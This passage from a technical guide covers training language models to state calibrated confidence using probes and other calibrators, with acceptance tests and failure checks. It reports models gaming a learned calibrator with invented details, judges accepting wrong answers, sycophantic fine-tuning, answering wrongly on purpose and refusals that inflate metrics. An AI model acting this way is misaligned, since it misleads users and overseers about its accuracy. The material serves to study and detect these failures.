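| After DCPO | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

The average probability of the response's tokens was the best alternative for ranking, so the trained model's stated confidence scored no higher than 0.865. The activations still contained useful information that the stated confidence did not reflect. On calibration, however, recalibrated stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe after training. The test covers only 145 problems, each answered four times, and the probe benefited from its own graded answers.

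An 8-billion-parameter forecasting model in the same paper did not show this gap in ranking. A probe and the model's stated probability ranked forecasts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093. Rescaling the stated probabilities might have been enough for that model, while the mathematics model had more to gain from further confidence training.

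### When to keep the calibrator

Removing a fact-checker saves a lot of computation, but developers who run their own model can keep a probe with little extra computation. The main reason to remove a probe is that confidence stated in the answer stays with it when another program reads it.

Probe-SD could not train the model to lower its confidence in mistakes it makes consistently, because the probe used as its calibrator also gave them high scores. When Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer to an MMLU question however the options were ordered, the probe still gave it an average score of 0.67, and the trained model stated a confidence of 0.69. A fact-checker might catch these mistakes, but the model can't learn to reproduce its verdicts if nothing in the model's activations distinguishes the mistakes from right answers. Where such mistakes have serious consequences, the fact-checker has to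 keep running at inference.

Keeping the calibrator doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence in a new domain, because the calibrator may fail there too. Xi and colleagues applied the TriviaQA probe to MATH-500, where the model gets 94% of the problems right. The probe still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.864, but its ECE was 0.398, almost entirely from underconfidence. The Probe-SD model, also trained only on TriviaQA, had an AUROC of 0.872 and an ECE of 0.053. A calibrator is worth keeping in a new domain if it can look up evidence there, or if the developers can refit it on newly graded answers more easily than they can retrain the model.

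If questions suddenly become much harder, the original probe would be somewhat safer than the model's stated confidence until developers can recalibrate either one with new graded answers. The model answers about 73% of TriviaQA questions correctly but only about 7% of SimpleQA questions. Probe-SD greatly reduced ECE on SimpleQA, from 0.661 to 0.113, compared with 0.075 for the probe, but the model's stated confidence was still often well above 7%.

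**Later updates to the model.** Later training can undo confidence training. Rewarding only correct answers may bring back the overconfidence that this reward produced in earlier experiments. New skills also change which questions the model can answer, so its old confidence may become too low. Developers should keep the calibrator, its training data and the code that builds the targets, even if users never receive g. After an update, they will have to refit the calibrator to the new model's answers before using it to train confidence again.

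A calibrator can still be used for auditing by running it on a sample of answers in the background. A growing gap between c and g would reveal a change before anyone has graded the answers. Probes can also reveal changes that the model's written reasoning omits. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports an experiment that removed one news article at a time from the forecasting model's prompt. In 107 of the 460 cases where this clearly moved the forecast, the reasoning did not change beyond its normal variation. The probe's score moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those 107 cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

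The calibrator used for auditing should differ from g, the one used in training. A model that has learned to match g will also match it where g is wrong, so the gap between their confidence estimates can stay small while both are badly calibrated. A second calibrator, fitted to different data or using retrieval, is more likely to expose errors that the model shares with g.

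## How the training goes wrong and the checks that show it

Training pushes the gap between stated confidence c and the calibrator's estimate g towards zero, so the gap usually shrinks steadily. Several failures leave it small while c drifts away from the model's accuracy, and developers who watch only the gap can miss them.

### Exploiting the calibrator

If training also changes the answers, the model can learn to write answers that the calibrator overrates. Suppose its answers about obscure rivers are right 60% of the time and the calibrator gives them g = 0.6. The model then adds survey dates and tributary names, some of them invented. Such details usually accompanied correct facts in the calibrator's training data, so g rises to 0.9. Stated confidence rises with it, so the gap between the two stays at zero, but accuracy is still 60%.

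The gap penalty alone does little to encourage this, because the penalty is zero before and after. The fuller rewards derived earlier do encourage it. When c equals g, the reward y − g(1 − c)² − (1 − g)c² averages p − g(1 − g). With p = 0.6, that average rises from 0.36 to 0.51 as g goes from 0.6 to 0.9. If g also replaces y on ungraded questions, the average is g², which rises from 0.36 to 0.81. RLCR has the opposite effect because it scores confidence against outcomes. For a model with 60% accuracy, the average reward is 0.36 when it states 0.6 and 0.27 when it states 0.9.

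Researchers have studied this problem in other learned rewards and call it over-optimisation. Pushing an imperfect proxy too far can make the true score worse. To track this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one reward model in place of human judges and trained a second, the proxy, on its labels. They then optimised against the proxy and tracked the first model's score.

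DPO has the same weakness. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models to write summaries with DPO, IPO and a third loss. As the models drifted from the reference model, their summaries got better and then worse. When the limits on drift were weak, most runs peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The training loss was a poor guide to quality, so developers should save several checkpoints during the first pass and grade answers from each.

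*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes the closest parallel to an exploited calibrator. A Qwen3-4B model answered GSM8K questions and judged its own answers without the answer key. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer answers the judge accepted over ones it rejected. The answer format discouraged reasoning, which kept accuracy low. After training, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou chose the pairs using the answer key instead, the gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy hardly changed, so the inflation came from the judge and not from DPO alone.

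Zhou found the problem only by grading answers against an answer key not used in training. The wrong answers the judge accepted had become shorter and looked tidy, so a check for padding or boastful language would have missed them. Other judges also accepted wrong answers, as the table shows for one of the three training runs.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
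| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

A second calibrator can miss the same errors as the first if both score how plausible an answer looks. Training against all three judges together did not help, as the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

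When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when a prompt merely told it to recompute the solution. A similar judge, which solved each question without seeing the model's answer, accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in a run that used it as the reward. This method requires a judge that can solve the questions, and on programming problems it made the weakest judge slightly worse.

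A calibrator fitted to graded answers might resist exploitation better than Zhou's judge, which was a prompted model giving a verdict. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B online, rewarding each answer with a calibrator's probability, g, that it was correct. They recalibrated the calibrator on 1,024 graded answers from other models and then froze it. Over 100 training steps, the average g stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the model's true accuracy, with no sign that the model was exploiting the calibrator. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as when the answer key determined the reward.

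That result is encouraging, but it comes from one short run, and the researchers work for the company that built the calibrator. The model also had less room to exploit the calibrator. A judge's acceptance rate can exceed accuracy by no more than the share of wrong answers, and in Zhou's experiments this gap was only about 0.09 to 0.13 when the models reasoned step by step and were mostly right. Exploitation also depends partly on chance. When Zhou repeated the DPO experiment with a Gemma model, only three of five runs showed it.

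Two protections described earlier, keeping the answer text the same within each DPO pair and applying an online confidence reward only to the confidence tokens, stop training from changing the answers directly. The answers can still change indirectly, so fresh graded answers are still needed. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (a 2025 survey) also recommends tracking the distribution of scores and inspecting answers that score unusually high without independent support. The warning sign is a rise in average g without a matching rise in accuracy, and even 100 graded answers would be enough to reveal a difference of 30 points.

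### Reporting the average

A model's stated confidence can also match its overall accuracy without being any higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Both models in the table are right 60% of the time.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 on half the answers and 0.3 on the rest, both correct | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

The Brier score differs because it can be split into three parts:

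Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared difference between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level. Resolution is the average squared difference between accuracy at each level and overall accuracy. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is overall accuracy. Both models have a reliability of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.24. The model that always states 0.6 has a resolution of 0, while the other has a resolution of 0.09 because accuracy in each of its two groups differs from overall accuracy by 30 percentage points.

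Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found this pattern in real models in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. On 842 questions, they compared stated confidence, converted from verbal labels, with the agreement among ten sampled answers. Stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.037 against 0.070) but half the resolution, so its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147). *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) shows the pattern more clearly in a model that was 99% accurate on clean images. The model's stated confidence and a confidence measure from inside the model both looked well calibrated, but the AUROC was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for the internal measure.

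Reward training can push a model's confidence towards the average. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on HotpotQA with RLCR and tested them on four question sets. Average ECE fell for all three, but so did AUROC, for example from 0.79 to 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B. The comparison exaggerates the harm because the untrained models' confidence came from 16 sampled answers, while the RLCR models each stated a number after a single answer. When Damani and colleagues compared stated confidence before and after RLCR, AUROC rose.

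One cause is a starting model that rarely states moderate confidence, a problem Wang and colleagues addressed with their warm start. Another is a shortage of graded answers. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) compared two training methods and found similar ECEs in most cases. But with few labels, the method that relied on labels alone had a worse AUROC, which suggests it had learned little beyond average accuracy.

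A histogram of the model's stated confidence, c, will usually reveal the problem, as will similar average confidence on easy and hard questions. Developers should then compare the AUROC of c with that of the calibrator's score, g, on the same answers. If g separates correct from incorrect answers well and c doesn't, the model hasn't learned the calibrator's signal and may need to state more varied confidence values before training. If g does no better than c, the calibrator needs replacing, and further training against it won't help.

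### Stale calibrators

A calibrator is fitted to answers from one version of the model, so its estimates can become wrong as training changes the model's accuracy. If accuracy on river questions rises from 60% to 75% while the calibrator's estimate g stays at 0.6, the reward keeps the model's stated confidence c at 0.6, and the model becomes underconfident by 15 points. If accuracy falls to 45%, the model becomes overconfident by the same amount. The gap between c and g can be zero in both cases, so developers have to compare average g with accuracy on the model's recent answers to detect the error.

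A change in the questions can have the same effect as a change in the model. In their main run, Agnihotri and Kapoor measured an ECE of 0.074 for the frozen calibrator on the model's own answers. They then trained on 1,758 problems that the model mostly got wrong. The average g was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. The calibrator still ranked those answers well, with an AUROC of 0.89, so the main problem was the scale of its scores. They suggest recalibrating on about 100 graded hard answers. They did not test this on the hard problems, but refitting on about 100 graded answers to programming questions cut the calibrator's ECE from 0.142 to 0.090.

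Some probes may go stale faster than others as the model trains. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) fitted probes to early checkpoints of a model and tested them on later ones. One kind of probe still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint, while another kind's fell from 0.67 to 0.56. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) found that fine-tuning a small number of weights had inconsistent effects on linear probes and made some worse. Neither result shows whether the probes' scores stayed calibrated.

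If ranking has deteriorated, developers have to refit the whole calibrator. They can reuse old graded answers by weighting each one by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one. If the probability of answering "412 km" has risen from 0.6 to 0.75 and that of "380 km" has fallen from 0.3 to 0.15, the weights are 1.25 and 0.5. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) used this kind of weighting to retrain a reward model every few updates, and the language model trained with it did better. Weighting can't supply answers that the old model never gave, so developers still need to grade some new ones.

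Frequent refitting is also risky. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), a reward model updated during training without balancing soon became little better than chance, and the language model ended up worse than with a frozen reward model. Balanced updates avoided the collapse and beat the frozen version. Developers should therefore test a refitted calibrator on held-out answers before it replaces the old one. With DPO, they also need new answers and new pairs, because the old pairs still contain the old values of g.

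### Inherited errors

The calibrator's mistakes are hardest to notice when the model makes them too. Sampling agreement and probes can give a high score to a mistake the model repeats every time. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that training on consensus can reinforce a wrong answer that was already the most common, because agreement provides no independent evidence.

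Developers can find such errors by sampling several answers to each test question and examining the questions that always get the same answer. If 80% of those answers are right and the average confidence is 0.97, the model is overconfident by 17 points on the answers that seem most reliable. Overall ECE may not reveal this if the model is underconfident on other answers in the same confidence range.

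One remedy is to add graded examples of common misconceptions to the calibrator's training data. If the model's activations don't distinguish misconceptions from facts, the only option is to keep a fact-checker running after training.

Some inherited errors begin with the grader. Ghosh and colleagues had people check 200 automatic grades, and the checkers agreed with 195. The other five were correct mathematical answers that the grader had marked wrong because of their formatting, out of about 50 answers graded by that method. If 10% of answers were wrongly rejected in this way, measured accuracy in mathematics would be about 10 points too low. A model that had learned this bias would still look calibrated if the final test used the same grader as the calibrator's training data. Someone therefore has to check a sample of the test grades by hand.

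### Numbers that contradict the words

Training that changes only the final number can leave it at odds with the text before it, as happened with ConfTuner.

A model's stated confidence can also conflict with what it does. Ghosh and colleagues asked untrained Qwen2.5 models for a confidence from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of 15,000 responses were 90 or higher. Separately, the models could answer each question or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing. Answering gains points on average when the chance of being right is above two thirds, but the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated at least 90. The rank correlation between the numerical scores and five verbal labels was only 0.13, though a high correlation would be hard to get when nearly all the numbers are near the top of the scale.

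Training against outcomes doesn't necessarily make a model's stated confidence stable. Yu and colleagues sampled responses from a Llama model trained with RLCR and found that it stated different confidence levels for answers with the same meaning. Some variation is reasonable, since one line of reasoning can be stronger than another, but a difference caused only by wording is noise.

Developers can test for these contradictions by sampling the model's stated confidence repeatedly after a fixed answer, asking for it in a second format, and letting the model decline to answer under a known scoring rule. A separate model can rate whether the wording fits the number. If the two often conflict, the training text should change both, as Probe-SD does for confidence figures within the reasoning. If users read the whole response, the acceptance test should include people's judgments of how confident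 the response sounds.

### Damage from later training

A model can pass every test and then lose its calibration when developers train it for something else. Rewarding only correct answers may cause this, and so may rewarding the model for pleasing users, because it may learn to agree confidently with whatever a user believes (sycophancy).

In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) compared the original Qwen3-8B with two fine-tuned versions. The neutral control had supervised training on 3,000 TriviaQA questions with correct answers. The other version had 750 steps of GRPO on prompts that contained a planted wrong answer. The reward was 1 for agreeing with that answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging, with a bonus of up to 0.5 for confident language.

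All three then answered 1,000 MMLU questions from five subjects. The ECE intervals are 95% bootstrap intervals, computed by recalculating ECE on many random resamples of the questions.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 |
| Neutral fine-tuning | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 |
| Sycophantic GRPO | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 |

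The sycophantic version had the highest ECE, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.38 against the original and 0.41 against the control). Despite the paper's title, the experiment did not find a collapse. It can't rule out a small effect either, since an increase of 0.006 is much smaller than the width of the intervals.

Sahoo also rescaled all three models using 200 graded questions and tested them on the other 800. ECE fell to 0.060 for the original, 0.037 for the control and 0.042 for the sycophantic version. Sahoo interprets the difference between the last two as a lasting trace of sycophantic training, but the original model, which had no such training, had a higher ECE than both. Sampling noise also raises ECE substantially, because ECE adds up absolute differences that would otherwise partly cancel. With 800 questions in 11 bins, even a perfectly calibrated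 model would score about 0.04 on average.

The design also limits what the result can show about stated confidence. Sahoo measured confidence from the probabilities of the four option letters, so the study could have missed a change in the confidence numbers the model writes. It also tested only one model, which often resisted the planted answers before training, and fine-tuned it for a fairly short period.

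Any later training stage could damage the model's stated confidence, so developers should repeat the acceptance test after each one. If all scores have shifted in the same direction, rescaling may be enough. If AUROC has fallen, developers have to train confidence again with a refitted calibrator. Mixing confidence examples into the later training could prevent the damage, though none of the studies here tests how many are needed.

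### An acceptance test

An acceptance test checks whether the model can be used without its calibrator. It needs newly graded questions that were not used to fit or recalibrate the calibrator or to train the model. Some should come from the training domain and some from other domains that users are likely to ask about, with separate results for each, because calibration may not carry over to new domains. Yu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, after training on HotpotQA with Rewarding Doubt, had an ECE of 0.18 on that dataset but 0.33 on web-search questions. The untrained model's sampling-based confidence had an ECE of 0.20 on those web-search questions.

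The trained model should face four comparisons on the same questions.

| Comparison | Result to look for |
|---|---|
| Untrained model's stated confidence | Lower Brier score and higher AUROC |
| Untrained model's confidence after rescaling | Lower Brier score and higher AUROC |
| Model trained on outcomes | Lower Brier score with the same graded answers and a similar amount of computation |
| Calibrator, scoring the trained model's answers | A loss no larger than the limit set in advance |

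Rescaling should use the same graded answers as the other methods. Comparing the outcome-trained model with the calibrator-trained one shows whether the calibrator was worth building. If the outcome-trained model does as well, developers can use the simpler method, training on outcomes, next time.

A report of these results has to include accuracy and the refusal rate, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to answer wrongly on purpose, as Tan and colleagues showed. Refusals can also make confidence look better than it is. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and always states a confidence of 0.6, so its AUROC is 0.5. After training, it refuses 30 questions at random with a confidence of 0, and it still states 0.6 on the other 70, of which it gets 42 right. If the grader counts refusals as wrong, AUROC rises to 0.76 and ECE stays at zero, although the model has learned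 nothing about which answers are right.

A model can start refusing questions even when the reward is meant to train only its confidence. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, Mistral-7B trained with Rewarding Doubt had a high AUROC of 0.91 on HotpotQA, but it refused 34.5% of the questions. Developers should calculate calibration both for all questions and for only those the model answered. Accuracy should count refusals as missing answers, so that a model can't improve its score by attempting only easy questions.

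The test also has to be large enough. If 100 answers fall in one confidence bin and 70% are right, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. The 95% interval is about ±9 points, so a stated confidence of 0.75 would be consistent with perfect calibration. Reducing the margin to ±3 points takes about 900 answers in that bin. If the test includes several answers to each question, the bootstrap should resample whole questions, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

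Comparing the model's and calibrator's Brier scores on the same answers needs fewer answers than checking individual bins. For each answer, the developers calculate (c − y)² − (g − y)², where c is the model's stated confidence, g is the calibrator's estimate, and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. They then average the differences. If c and g typically differ by 0.2, 1,000 independent answers give a margin of about plus or minus 0.01, which is small enough to detect a moderate loss in Brier score even when individual bins have too few answers to interpret.

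Before they see any results, the developers should decide how much worse than the calibrator the model may be. For example, they might allow its Brier score to be 0.02 higher in the training domain and 0.04 higher elsewhere. Probe-SD's average loss on unfamiliar datasets was 0.03, which would pass a limit of 0.04 but fail one of 0.02, so someone who chose the limit afterwards could justify either decision. The right limit depends on the use, since an extra error does much more harm in a medical system than in a trivia game.

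The model passes only if the whole 95% interval for the loss is below the limit. If the limit is 0.02 and the average loss is 0.015, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.025, the result is undecided and the developers need more graded answers. If the model passes in the training domain but fails elsewhere, they can remove the calibrator for questions in that domain and keep it running for the rest.
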